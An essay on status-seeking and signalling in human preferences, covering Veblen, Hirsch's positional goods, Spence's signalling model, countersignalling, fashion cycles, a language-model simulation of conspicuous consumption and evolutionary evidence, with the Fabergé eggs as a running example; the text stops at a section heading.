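# Signalling and Status in Human Preferences, and What They Mean for Welfare and Utopia

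## What it means to want something for its status

Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, and it shows in the respect and deference they give. People go to great lengths to get things that bring it, such as elite degrees, expensive watches, refined tastes and admired careers. Economists, anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have asked how much people want these things for the status they bring, or for what they show others about their owner. Some have thought that these motives explain a great deal of the wanting. Adam Smith held a version of this view in the eighteenth century, and Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), made it central to his explanation of why people accumulate wealth at all. The view matters to a society that tries to give people what they want, because a society that can give everyone a warm house still can't give everyone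 the best house in the street.

The view is harder to state than it looks, as Malcolm Forbes's collection of Fabergé eggs shows. From 1885 until the Russian Revolution, the jeweller Carl Fabergé made Easter eggs of gold, enamel and precious stones for the imperial family. Forbes, an American magazine publisher, collected them, and by 1985 he and the Kremlin had ten each. That year he bought the Cuckoo Egg at Sotheby's in New York for $1,760,000. It had sold for about $150,000 in 1973, and *Fabergé/Price of an egg in New York*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gave the tie with the Kremlin as one explanation for the increase. According to Carpenter's *The Curse of the Fabergé Eggs*, the auctioneer brought down his gavel and announced the score, eleven to ten. A year later Forbes bought a twelfth egg and announced that the home team was still ahead. He died in 1990. The Soviet Union collapsed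 soon afterwards, and papers from newly opened archives showed that Fabergé had not made three of the twelve for the czars, which put the Kremlin ahead, ten to nine.

Forbes may have wanted the eggs themselves, the admiration they brought him, or more eggs than the Kremlin had. The discovery in the archives would not have affected the first desire, since the enamel was as good as ever, but it would have frustrated the third. However, a lover of Russian history who cared nothing for rivalry would also mind losing the link with the czars, so disappointment at the discovery wouldn't show that Forbes wanted to outdo the Kremlin. An imaginary case is a better test. If the Kremlin found three more eggs in a cellar, nothing about Forbes's eggs would change, and he would have reason to be sorry only if he cared about the count.

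### The vocabulary

People gain status through prestige, which is deference that others give freely to someone skilled or generous, or through dominance, which is deference won by threat. An egg collector who opens his cabinet to scholars and visitors earns prestige. A signal is an action or possession from which other people infer a quality they cannot see. It is credible because those who lack the quality would find it harder to produce. For example, paying for a winning bid at Sotheby's is a more credible signal of wealth than claiming to be rich, because a poor person could make the claim but could not pay for the bid.

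A high-class good is a possession, taste or pursuit that people associate with those of high standing. It need not cost much. Tambling (2022), in *How Fabergé cornered the market in gifts for the Edwardian elite*, describes a London branch that never advertised and had no shop front until 1911. Customers with an introduction walked upstairs and knocked. A simple silver case from there cost £5, so owning one was little evidence of wealth, but it did suggest that the owner had social connections.

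Philosophers also distinguish terminal value, which a thing has for someone who wants it for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has for what it brings. One man wants his egg because he loves looking at it, while another wants his because it gets him invited to dinner. Many people want a thing for both reasons.

Veblen coined the best-known term in the field, conspicuous consumption, for spending meant to display wealth or standing. He reasoned that people award esteem only on evidence, so the rich have to make their wealth visible, either by wasting time or by wasting goods. Idleness works about as well as spending in a village, where gossip reaches everyone, but spending works better in a city, where strangers know a person only by what he wears and carries. The striving has no natural end, because people measure themselves against each other and a general rise in wealth doesn't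 change the ranking. Veblen allowed for other motives, including comfort, security, power and a dislike of futile effort, but he thought emulation was stronger than any of them. He argued from everyday observation and a speculative history of "barbarian" societies, so his book is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as proof.

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the positional good in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Philosophers mostly follow a later definition by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, which says roughly that a positional good's worth to its owner depends on how it ranks against what others have. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, rereads the book and concludes that Hirsch instead meant scarce goods whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. These include Old Masters, leadership jobs and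 status symbols, but also seashore, which people enjoy for the sea. When incomes rise, more people bid for such goods but the supply hardly grows, so they go to whoever ranks highest in money or qualifications, and economic growth therefore disappoints. A good can be positional in this sense even if nobody wants it out of vanity. Donald Hirsch, in *Note Biografiche*, reflecting on his father's book 25 years later, pointed out that a strict limit on carbon emissions would make the right to emit a positional good of this kind.

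Fabergé's eggs are positional goods in Hirsch's sense, regardless of how anyone feels about them. The firm made 50 for the Romanovs, of which 43 survive and only seven belong to private collectors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Fabergé Egg Gifted by Russia's Last Czar Breaks World Record* (2025). Two bidders who cared only about the enamel would still drive up the price, so fierce competition for a good doesn't prove that anyone wants it for status. Comparison doesn't prove it either. Tyssedal gives the example of headphones that sound worse once their owner has tried a better pair, which can happen to someone who doesn't care how his own pair ranks.

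A positional preference is a preference about one's rank rather than what one has in absolute terms. A contest over rank is zero-sum, meaning one party's gain equals the others' loss. For example, Forbes could not pull ahead of the Kremlin without the Kremlin falling behind.

### Four claims in one sentence

"He wants it for the status" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

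(a) *The capacity for the taste evolved because it won status.* Perhaps those of our ancestors who prized rare and difficult workmanship gained allies or mates by it and left more children. Status would then explain why humans can love a Fabergé egg, but a particular collector may or may not be seeking status.

(b) *Status motivates the person now, whether or not he knows it.* He wants the egg as a means to admiration, or to what admiration brings, and would give it up for something that served that purpose better.

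(c) *The thing wanted is rank itself.* He wants to be ahead of others for its own sake. He would welcome admiration but could do without it, as long as he knew he was ahead.

(d) *He acquired the taste by seeking status, but it no longer depends on status.* He bought his first egg to impress people. Twenty years later, he loves the eggs and would still love them if nobody else did.

Within a few chapters, Veblen made two of these claims and came close to a third. He wrote that the aim of accumulating wealth is to rank high in comparison with the rest of the community, which is (c). He also argued that wealth has to be on view for others to grant esteem, which is (b). He came close to (d) when he explained why gentlefolk find manual work degrading. Labour had long been a mark of weakness and subjection, he argued, so "by a mental short-cut" people came to feel that it was base in itself. All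 three claims may be true, of different people or of the same person at different times, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The difference between (a) and (b) is the difference between a desire's function and its motive. The function is the effect that explains why people have the desire, and the motive is what the person is after. People like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but a child eating honey is after the taste, and would be just as happy with a sweetener that has no calories. Someone who argues that the collector "really" wants mates, because a love of fine things once helped attract them, has mistaken a function for a motive.

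Unconscious motives make this harder, since a collector may sincerely say he only cares about the enamel and still depend on his admirers. We can tell an unconscious motive from a function because the motive responds to the person's circumstances. If his admirers disappear, a collector who is moved by admiration will eventually lose interest, whatever he believes about himself. An evolved liking persists regardless, as the liking for sugar does in people who have never been short of food.

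A person can also act from a terminal value and a status motive at the same time. In *Not all signalling/status behaviors are bad*, the pseudonymous forum writer Stabilizer takes the case of someone who wants to be healthy and also wants to look good. Vanity usually improves the person's health by getting them to exercise, but in anorexia it destroys their health. Nobody can tell which motive is stronger until the two favor different actions.

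### Three ways to tell them apart

To see whether the collector wants his egg for its status, we can consider cases in which owning it would bring him little or no status. For example, he could have the egg only if no one ever found out, every household might get one, or eggs might go out of fashion.

| What is true of the collector | No one will ever know | Everyone owns one | Eggs go out of fashion |
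|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The taste evolved because it won status | Still enjoys it | Still enjoys it, unless what evolved was a taste for rarity | Still enjoys it |
| (b) Status moves him now | Loses interest | Loses interest | Sells, and buys whatever people admire next |
| (c) He wants rank itself | Keeps it, so long as he can count himself ahead | Looks for a finer egg or another contest | Goes where his rivals have gone |
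| (d) Status taught him a taste that now stands alone | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Real cases seldom fit the table neatly. Secrecy, for example, does not rule out a wish for admiration. The Smithsonian magazine article reports that an anonymous buyer paid $30.2 million for the Winter Egg in December 2025, but someone can hide from the newspapers and still show the egg to dinner guests. The last empress, Alexandra, had little standing left to gain from a jewel. Tambling describes how she kept her own eggs behind a corner sofa in a private room of a secluded palace, among knick-knacks and family portraits. The eggs were Easter presents from her husband, and many carried portraits of her children, so affection explains the arrangement at least as well as a love of enamel does. Affection is not on the list of four, and in a case like hers status may have nothing to do with the matter.

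The writer and gardener Vita Sackville-West called Fabergé's customers "offensively rich" in print, but Tambling writes that she reportedly displayed the jewelled flowers her mother had left her beside fresh ones from the garden. How she treated the flowers at home is probably better evidence of whether she liked them than what she wrote about Fabergé's customers.

Adam Smith expected people to move on once everyone owned one. Hurtado and Paganelli (2022), in *Diamonds are not forever*, read him as holding that "diamonds" get their value from a desire for distinction, so once they are as plentiful as knitted stockings, people must find some new scarce thing to be seen with. They think this is already happening, with charitable gifts and certificates of ownership for digital art replacing designer handbags, which factories can copy exactly. People behave this way under (b) or (c), whereas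 under (d) they would still find the old diamonds appealing.

Veblen thought that much of what passes for a love of beauty would fail here. He imagined an owner who enjoys a hand-wrought silver spoon and then learns that it is an imitation only a trained eye could detect. Its usefulness to the owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would drop at once by "eighty or ninety per cent". The figure is a guess. Veblen's explanation was that the owner had been enjoying the expense and calling it beauty, mostly without being aware of it. If so, the pleasure was sincere and the case still belongs under (b). But the owner may instead care that a particular craftsman made the spoon by hand, and would care about that even alone on an island. A flood of genuine hand-made spoons could separate these two readings, though a flood of fakes could not, because an owner who still loved his own spoon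 among many genuine ones had not valued it for its rarity.

Fabergé has already been through the third situation. Vladimir Nabokov's rich Russian family had every chance to acquire the taste, but despised his work as "grotesque garishness". The Christian Science Monitor's *Faberge as Artist and Craftsman* takes the remark from an essay on what became of the pieces after 1918. Émigrés who had to sell their valuables after the Revolution found most of their Fabergé harder to sell than jewellery with more expensive stones, and the Winter Egg itself sold for £450 at some point between 1929 and 1933. These prices are weak evidence about taste, because desperate sellers and a shortage of rich buyers would have pushed them down anyway. Better evidence would be a person who bought a piece at the height of the fashion and was still fond of it when it was least fashionable. By Veblen's account such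 people are rare. He observed that this year's bonnet pleases people far more than last year's, and that the pleasure is for the most part quite sincere, yet after a quarter of a century nobody could say which of the two was more beautiful. A taste that changes every year along with everyone else's has not become independent of status.

The three situations do little to distinguish (a) from (d), since an evolved taste and a well-learned one both persist once the audience is gone. Upbringing can distinguish them, because a taste learned through status should be missing in people who grew up where the thing had no status, while an evolved one should still appear. The Nabokovs are at least a counterexample to any universal love of jewelled eggs, but they are not evidence against an evolved capacity to admire fine work, which could attach to eggs in one family and to something plainer in another.

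### Why the answer matters

We can predict what Forbes will bid without settling these questions, but we have to settle them to give him what he wants. Imagine an optimiser, an agent such as a very capable AI that reshapes the world to score as high as possible on a given goal, and suppose its goal is to satisfy people's preferences. If collectors have come to love the eggs for their own sake, it can make enough equally fine eggs for everyone. If they want admiration, it has to provide admirers, or whatever they hoped the admirers would bring, rather than eggs. If they want to rank above other collectors, making more eggs won't help, because moving one collector up moves another down. And if it knows only that a love of fine things once won status for their ancestors, it can't yet tell which of these to provide. Someone designing a society faces the same choice with fewer means, and has to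 decide what to build before anyone has run the tests that would tell these desires apart.

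## Models of signalling and of competition for rank

Economists usually assume a motive, such as wanting to pass for rich or to rank above the neighbours, and work out how people with that motive would behave, rather than asking what someone like Forbes wanted. In some of their models people spend money to show a quality they already have, and in others they spend it just to rank above other people.

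### Showing a hidden quality

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. He argued that employers can use education to tell them apart, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people need less time, money and effort to get it.

Suppose employers pay 10 to anyone they believe is able and 4 to anyone they believe is less able. Each unit of education costs an able person 1 and a less able person 2. Employers believe that people with at least *s* units are able and that everyone else is less able. Getting more than *s* units, or some but fewer than *s*, adds cost without raising pay, so everyone chooses either *s* units or none.

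- An able person ends up with 10 − *s* by getting the education and 4 by skipping it, so it is worth getting as long as *s* is no more than 6.
- A less able person ends up with 10 − 2*s* by getting it and 4 by skipping it, so it is not worth getting as long as *s* is at least 3.

Any level from 3 to 6 therefore separates the two types (at exactly 3 or 6, one type is indifferent, and we assume it does what employers expect). Employers then find that everyone with the education is able and nobody else is, so they have no reason to change their beliefs. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming. A requirement of 6 sorts people no better than one of 3 and leaves able people with 4, the same as everyone else, but it can last just as long.

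Even the lowest level of signalling that separates able people from the rest leaves people worse off on average than no signalling. If half the people are able and employers can't tell which half, they pay everyone the average, 7. With signalling at level 3, able people earn 10 and spend 3 on the signal, so they still end up with 7, while everyone else's pay falls from 7 to 4. Able people gain from signalling only if they are a minority. If one person in five is able, everyone earns 5.2 without signalling, so an able person gains 1.8 from it.

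This leaves out one benefit, which Spence acknowledged: employers who know who is able can give people work that suits them. Some requirements lack even this benefit. Suppose employers assume that anyone without 1 unit of education is less able, and treat everyone who has it as average. Everyone will get it, because able people then keep 6 and the others keep 5, while anyone who skipped it would get 4. Employers therefore learn nothing from the credential. Two equally able groups can also end up with different requirements. In one of Spence's examples, any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education separates the able from the less able. Able men need 1.1 units and able women need 1.9 for the same pay, though no employer is prejudiced.

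Spence's applicants want wages, but the 10 and the 4 can also stand for amounts of respect, and the education for a watch or a refined accent. Spence pointed out that students need not think of themselves as signalling, as long as they respond to what graduates earn. The model therefore covers unconscious status motives as well as conscious ones.

In the example, able people spend 3 to gain 6, so the signal uses up half their gain. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, found the same fraction in the textbook case, where ability varies continuously. A person of ability θ gets θ if others judge him correctly, and a signal of size *a* costs him *a*/θ. Let *A*(θ) be the signal that people of ability θ send. If nobody is to want to pass for someone slightly more able, the extra cost of doing so must equal the extra reward, so *A*′(θ)/θ = 1. This gives *A*(θ) = θ²/2, which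 costs the sender θ/2, or half of what he gets.

More generally, they found that the wasted share is β/(β + σ) when β and σ are constant. Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived ability rises by one percent, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when real ability rises by one percent. The difficulty of the signal doesn't appear in the formula, so harder exams needn't reduce the waste. If every unit of education cost twice as much in our example, the lowest separating level would fall from 3 to 1.5, and able people would still spend 3. The waste does increase with the number of rivals. When people of evenly spread ability compete for a single prize and σ is 1, it is half of the surplus with two contestants and nine-tenths with ten. Frankel and Kartik count only what the signallers gain and lose, and they show that when abilities differ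 widely, better matching of people to work can be worth the cost of signalling.

### A contest for rank

People can also compete for rank without anyone learning anything. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bill, have the same income and are each deciding whether to buy a showy car. The car costs 3. Being ahead is worth 5, being behind is worth −5, and a tie is worth 0. In each cell, the first number is Ann's result and the second is Bill's.

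| | Bill abstains | Bill displays |
|---|---|---|
| Ann abstains | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| Ann displays | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If Bill doesn't buy a car, Ann gets 2 by buying one and 0 by not buying. If Bill buys, she gets −3 by buying and −5 by not buying. She does better to buy whatever Bill does, and he reasons the same way, so both buy and both end at −3. They are tied, as they would have been without the cars, but each is 3 poorer. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

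The result holds for any display that costs less than 5, and within that range a more expensive display leaves both neighbours worse off. At a cost of 4, for example, both end at −4. If the display costs more than 5, neither neighbour buys it, which is the reasoning behind proposals to tax status goods.

An externality is an effect on other people that someone has no reason to consider when making a choice, such as the smoke from a factory he owns. When Ann buys her car while Bill has none, she gains 2 and pushes him from 0 to −5. The economist Robert Frank calls this kind of harm a positional externality. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank 2005) compares the result to an arms race, in which rival nations spend more and more on weapons and none becomes safer.

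He illustrates it with two imaginary choices. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. The second is between four weeks of vacation where others have six and two weeks where others have one. He reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is bigger than their neighbours', but the longer vacation, which is shorter than other people's. If they live as they answer, they will work too much and buy too much house, because they care about the rank they gain from a bigger house and care little about the rank they lose by taking less vacation. The race depends on this difference, because if people cared as much about their rank in vacations, the pain of falling behind in leisure would offset the attraction of getting ahead in houses.

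People can be worse off for being behind others even if they feel no envy. Frank points out that an American family that spends less on housing than others in its community may have to send its children to below-average schools. Such a family may not care about rank at all, but because it wants a decent school, which is a positional good in Hirsch's sense, it would play the display game exactly as an envious family would.

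Ann and Bill would both welcome an agreement to buy no cars. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) shows that in a society of rich and poor, some people might refuse such an agreement. If everyone dislikes being below others and enjoys being above them, a planner who restrains conspicuous spending can make everyone better off. But if people dislike being below others and are also uneasy about being above them, the best plan for society as a whole makes the rich worse off. Hopkins compares the rich to a factory that pollutes a river, harms only people downstream, and doesn't benefit from having to pay for the damage.

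Hopkins also points out that models in which people care only about rank cannot produce the cascade in spending that Frank describes. Frank believes that larger houses at the top change what people just below consider acceptable, and that the effect spreads down to the middle. In rank-only models, including one that Frank published in 1985, each person's spending in equilibrium depends on the people below him, so a change at the top alone does not affect the middle. To produce a cascade, Hopkins has to assume that people mind how far behind they are as well as how many people are ahead. If cascades do happen, people must care about more than rank.

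### Why people at the top may abstain

The newly rich often flaunt their money, while old families look down on display. In Spence's model able people signal and the rest don't, so we might expect the richest people to show off most. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 1998) explains the old families' restraint as countersignalling, in which people at the top abstain from a signal to set themselves apart from people in the middle, who need it.

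Their example is a job interview in which applicants may mention their good school grades. A third of applicants are weak and worth 100 to the employer, a third are middling and worth 600, and a third are top applicants worth 900. Weak applicants would have to lie about their grades, and the risk of getting caught is as bad for them as losing 600. Middling and top applicants do have good grades, so they don't face this risk. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises all top applicants, half of middling ones and no weak ones. Suppose the employer assumes that only middling applicants mention their grades.

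A weak applicant who lies gets 600 − 600 = 0, so he keeps quiet and gets 100. A middling applicant gets 600 if she mentions her grades. If she keeps quiet, she is equally likely to be taken for a top applicant or a weak one, which is worth (900 + 100)/2 = 500, so she mentions them. A top applicant can rely on the boss's praise, so she keeps quiet and gets 900 instead of the 600 she would get by mentioning her grades. The employer's assumption is therefore correct, and only middling applicants mention their grades.

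Silence works for top applicants because it is too risky for middling ones to copy. If mentioning grades cost middling applicants more than 100, they would stop doing it, and top applicants could no longer set themselves apart by keeping quiet. Feltovich and colleagues conclude that making a signal more expensive can lead people at the top to use it again.

They also tested the idea on students at the University of Pittsburgh, in eight sessions of 16 players each. Each player drew a high, medium or low skill level, chose a good or a bad grade, and was paid according to the average skill of players with the same grade and test score. In half the sessions the test scores were random. In the other half high-skill players always passed and low-skill players always failed, so high-skill players could gain by choosing a bad grade, despite losing a small bonus. The theory predicted that all high-skill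 players would choose a good grade when the test was random and that none would when it was informative. In the first round nearly all of them chose a good grade in both versions. By the twelfth and last round, 11 of 12 still did so with the random test, compared with 7 of 16 with the informative one.

So some people can learn to countersignal for money within about an hour when they see the results after every round. Medium-skill players learned less well: only 23 of 32 chose the good grade in the last round of the informative version, when all of them should have. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Sadowski (2021) mentions wineries that hardly advertise and the many people on the 1996 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans who had no degree. Fabergé's London branch, which never advertised, would fit too. But these examples may have other explanations, since a student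 may leave Stanford because starting a company is a better use of their time, and a winery that sells out every year doesn't need to advertise.

### Why fashions pass

A signal can also lose its value because too many people can afford it. *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer 1995) models this as a dating game in which people use clothes to show what kind of partner they would be. A designer pays a fixed cost to create a design and, in Pesendorfer's earlier version of the model, nothing to produce each copy. At first the price is high, so only the most desirable partners, say the richest, have reason to buy. Once they have bought, the designer can earn more only by cutting the price and selling to others. As the design spreads, wearing it reveals less about the wearer. When enough people own it, a new design becomes profitable and the old one becomes obsolete. Under some conditions,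 everyone who buys clothes would be better off if fashion were banned.

Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004) objected in *Fashion Cycles in Economics* that the signalling account of fashion had too little to do with the facts, and called much theorising of this kind "creative writing masquerading as science". Pesendorfer defended the account in *Response to “Fashion Cycles in Economics”*. The account is plausible for handbags, but less so for baby names, which go in and out of fashion although they cost nothing.

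*The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) models fashions that rise and fall without status. It assumes only that people copy each other's likes as well as habits. A name, for example, spreads while many people like it and few use it. Once it is common, people who use it without much liking it have more influence than the enthusiasts, because they copy others less and so set a steadier example. Their indifference spreads, and later fewer people use the name.

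Acerbi and colleagues compared their simulations with records of American first names and of 154 dog breeds. In both records, whatever became popular quickly also went out of favor quickly, and a few favorites lasted for generations. Their copying model reproduced both patterns. A model based on status reproduced the quick rises and falls, but not classics such as the names John and Mary, because high-status people in the model dropped anything that became common. A fashion cycle alone is poor evidence of status-seeking, since copying can produce one too. The comparison doesn't rule out Pesendorfer's account of clothes, because they tested only a few simple models of status, none of which included prices.

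Other research on names supports this, at least on money. According to UC Davis, Hema Yoganarasimhan found that wealth and celebrity were not major influences on parents' choice of names, though parents might still be copying people they admire for other reasons. *Emily is so 2000* (Kish, 2021) describes a model from Carnegie Mellon University in which parents want a name that both fits in and stands out, and those two wishes are enough to keep names changing.

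### How something becomes prestigious

In all of these models, the modeller decides in advance what can serve as a signal. The models can explain why a man keeps wearing a tie once employers expect one, but not why employers came to expect a tie rather than a sash. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tries to fill this gap with a simulation in which prestige emerges as simulated people watch and talk to each other.

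They assume that people usually choose a display by asking themselves, in effect, what someone like them would do in that situation, rather than by calculating its benefits. People answer from what they have seen others do. A man who sees a watch on someone else remembers it, along with anything people said about it, and becomes a little more likely to buy one. If he buys it and someone admires it, he becomes more likely to buy such things again, and other people have another example to copy. Which object becomes popular can depend on early accidents.

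The simulated society had 50 buyers, each with a biography set in Los Angeles, and the language model Gemma-3-27B produced their decisions and conversation. Some had about $500 and others more than $100,000. On each of five simulated days they traded food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market, went through some everyday events, and then went on a first date with a new partner. Before the date the program described one thing the partner was wearing, such as a Rolex, and the couple talked for 80 turns. Their memories of the date carried over into the next day's market. In a control condition they only traded. Cross and colleagues ran each condition ten times and measured how much of the buying and bidding went to expensive status goods.

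| Condition | Status goods as share of purchases | Status goods as share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 21% | 12% |
| Dates | 35% | 31% |
| Dates, prices held at their starting level | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

Dates also drove up the prices of some status goods. For most goods, demand fell as the price rose. But for the Labubu, a collectible doll that became a craze in 2025, demand was about 1.45 percent higher when the price was 1 percent higher. Economists call this a Veblen effect. To test whether the high price attracted buyers or eager buyers pushed up the price, Cross and colleagues held prices fixed. Demand for status goods rose further, and they concluded that social influence, not price, was driving it.

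That conclusion goes too far, because the fixed prices were the starting prices, at which a Rolex was still expensive and still a credible sign of money. The test shows that demand didn't depend on *rising* prices, but buyers might still not have wanted a cheap Rolex. The results for invented brands show that the language model wasn't merely repeating what it had learned about Chanel, but the invented handbags had luxury prices and descriptions much like the real ones, so the model could still recognise them as luxuries. Removing the dates took away both the examples to copy and the audience to impress, so the comparison can't separate imitation from a wish to impress.

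The simulation does show how tastes can diverge without anyone planning it. The most expensive status good differed from run to run. When the buyers chose a colour for a social media banner, the Los Angeles group spread its choices widely, but more than 70 percent of a second group, whose biographies were set in Kerala, India, chose green. Dates moved both groups further towards green. They also raised the share who reposted morally outraged videos from 29 to 42 percent, and the share who chose a large public donation to charity from 26 to 35 percent.

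In another test, Cross and colleagues added "influencers" on the sixth day, who dismissed mainstream luxuries as inauthentic and praised streetwear in one version and vintage goods in the other. Demand for the praised goods rose sharply, and in one run a vintage film camera sold for between $3,150 and $6,100. The Chanel handbag kept its high price in both versions, so within ten simulated days the simulation reproduced how new status symbols emerge better than how old ones decline.

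It is also hard to know how much such a simulation reveals about people. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that language models give less varied answers than people do, and that the models' training data already contained some of the behaviour in question. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review of the field, found that researchers do too little to check their simulations against reality, and argued that language models may make this harder because it is difficult to see why they produce a given output. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that in several other experiments with groups of language models, the experimenter supplied both the structure of the world and the goal. Cross and colleagues did not tell their simulated buyers to seek status, but they did supply the setting, which included first dates and descriptions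 of what the buyers' partners were wearing.

### One purchase, many motives

Suppose a dentist pays $9,000 for a mechanical watch. He may love the workmanship. He may want patients to infer that he is good at his job, as in Spence's model, or want a better watch than his partner in the practice, as in the display game. Or he may have come to like such watches by copying his friends, who all have them, as in the simulations of Acerbi and colleagues. An economist can choose payoffs that make any of these motives lead to the same purchase at the same price. Ann and Bill's payoffs of 5 and −5 in the display game are assumptions rather than measurements.

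A model can therefore show that a status motive could produce the behaviour we see, but not that the dentist is acting on that motive. It can sometimes also show that the motive would have surprising effects, such as a credential that everyone needs and nobody learns anything from.

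## Evidence from evolution and from other societies

We assumed that Ann and Bill bought their cars because they wanted to be ahead. Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to find out whether real people want status and why our ancestors would have come to want it.

### Whether people want status for itself

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and several other fields. By status they meant respect, admiration and voluntary deference, so they covered prestige and left out dominance. They called a motive fundamental if it meets four criteria:

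- Satisfying it affects people's lasting well-being and health, not just their mood.
- It drives many kinds of behaviour in many settings.
- It does not derive from some other motive.
- People have it whatever their culture, sex, age or personality.

If status meets these criteria, most people value admiration for its own sake, even if they want a watch only as a means of getting it. Wanting admiration is still different from wanting rank itself.

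The evidence on the first criterion is broad but mostly correlational. In groups of friends, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status was one standard deviation higher were on average almost half a standard deviation happier. Business students became happier if their standing rose when they left for their first jobs, and less happy if it fell. Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days. Those who rated their standing in their community as low were more likely to fall ill. But these correlations could also arise because cheerful, healthy people win more respect, or merely feel more respected. In one experiment, people reported greater well-being after imagining a meeting with someone of low standing, which made them feel high by comparison. However, this was a passing effect, and the criterion concerns lasting ones.

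For the second criterion, Anderson and colleagues collected examples from offices, laboratories and police files. The vice presidents of one company all had desk sets with one pen until one of them got a set with two, and within four days they all had sets with three. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a better job title. Wilson and Daly, who studied killings in Detroit, concluded that threats to status were the most common trigger of deadly conflicts between men, which often began with something as small as a dispute over a turn at a pool table. Anderson and colleagues also count hard work, generosity, overconfidence and a reluctance to ask for help as ways of pursuing status. This list is so varied that almost any behaviour might count, so the most useful findings are those in which people give something up for status and get little else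 in return.

On the third criterion, they considered only one rival motive in detail, the need to belong. Leary, Cottrell and Phillips gave people false reports of how many members of their group wanted them as leader and how many wanted them in the group at all. Each report affected self-esteem independently of the other, so people seem to want more than acceptance. But the experiment did not rule out that people want status for the resources and influence it brings. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler provide better evidence on that point. They found that people in five countries would give up money for applause, even though it brought them nothing after the experiment.

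Tay and Diener's survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, which bears on the fourth criterion, found that people who felt respected reported greater well-being in every region. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless call the cross-cultural research scant. They also report a study in which only 55 percent of people wanted to be at or near the top of groups they actually belonged to. In later experiments, people chose a lower rank when they believed the group expected it of them, so the low figure may reflect tact more than a lack of ambition.

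### Prestige as payment for lessons

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argued that people defer to skilled people they don't fear in exchange for access to them. Suppose a young man wants to learn to hunt. He will learn more by copying the best hunter than by copying just anyone, but he has to spend a lot of time near the hunter, who otherwise has no reason to put up with him. So he runs errands for the hunter, praises him and gives way to him in argument. Other learners can then see who receives this treatment and choose a teacher without having to judge anyone's hunting. Once people treat the skilled this well, being admired brings benefits, and a desire for admiration can evolve.

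If this account is right, the people who receive deference should tend to be skilled. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed the field tests. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters did better at archery, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. In Fiji, villagers gave the title of "wise woman" to women they thought knew most about medicinal plants, but the researchers had not measured what the women knew. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, one team found no link between prestige and knowledge of plants. However, when the team had asked villagers to name important men, they mostly named men who held formal positions, so the team may have measured power instead of prestige.

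Another study of the Tsimane found that good hunters were highly respected but had no more influence than others when the village settled a dispute. Schooling and fluent Spanish did bring influence. The researchers suspected that respect for hunters was left over from a time when hunting mattered more. Jiménez and Mesoudi concluded that it is hard to say whether prestige and skill are related at all. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports both kinds of hierarchy but no relation between either one and knowledge of the task. The learning account explains why people might defer freely, but anthropologists have not yet shown that people usually defer to those worth learning from.

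### Status and the number of children

For natural selection to favour a desire for status, people with status must have left more descendants. In *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. They chose nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. The overall correlation between a man's status and his reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Status therefore accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in reproductive success between men.

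The link is much stronger among other primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi put the correlation between male rank and mating success there at 0.80. The closest human figure is 0.20 in societies where men may have several wives, and 0.13 where they may not. They also tested whether status matters less among foragers, who often share food and resist anyone who tries to dominate them. The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who tend gardens with simple tools and 0.18 for farmers. It was 0.29 for herders, but that figure came from only 15 results and the difference was not statistically significant. If modern foragers resemble ancient ones, higher status already meant more children before anyone farmed.

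High-status men had more children mainly because they fathered more, and less because more of their children survived. The reasons can differ even within one society. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, Tsimane men who could win a fight had more children within marriage than other men their age. So did men whom others respected for their skill or character, but these men also lost fewer children and married women who had started having children younger. High-status men can also have more children without being wealthy. In *Polygyny without wealth*, a study of BaYaka foragers in Central Africa, men with several wives had more living children than other men their age, and others in their camp liked to give them presents in an experimental game.

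These studies measured status in several ways, including strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence. Von Rueden and Jaeggi say that only political influence comes close to status as they define it, while the others are traits that tend to confer it. A strong, healthy man might have many admirers and many children even if the admiration did not help him have them. The results also concern men, although women compete for status too. At most, they support the claim that a desire for status evolved because status helped men have more children, but they do not show that the men with the most children were seeking status.

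### Peacocks and the price of honesty

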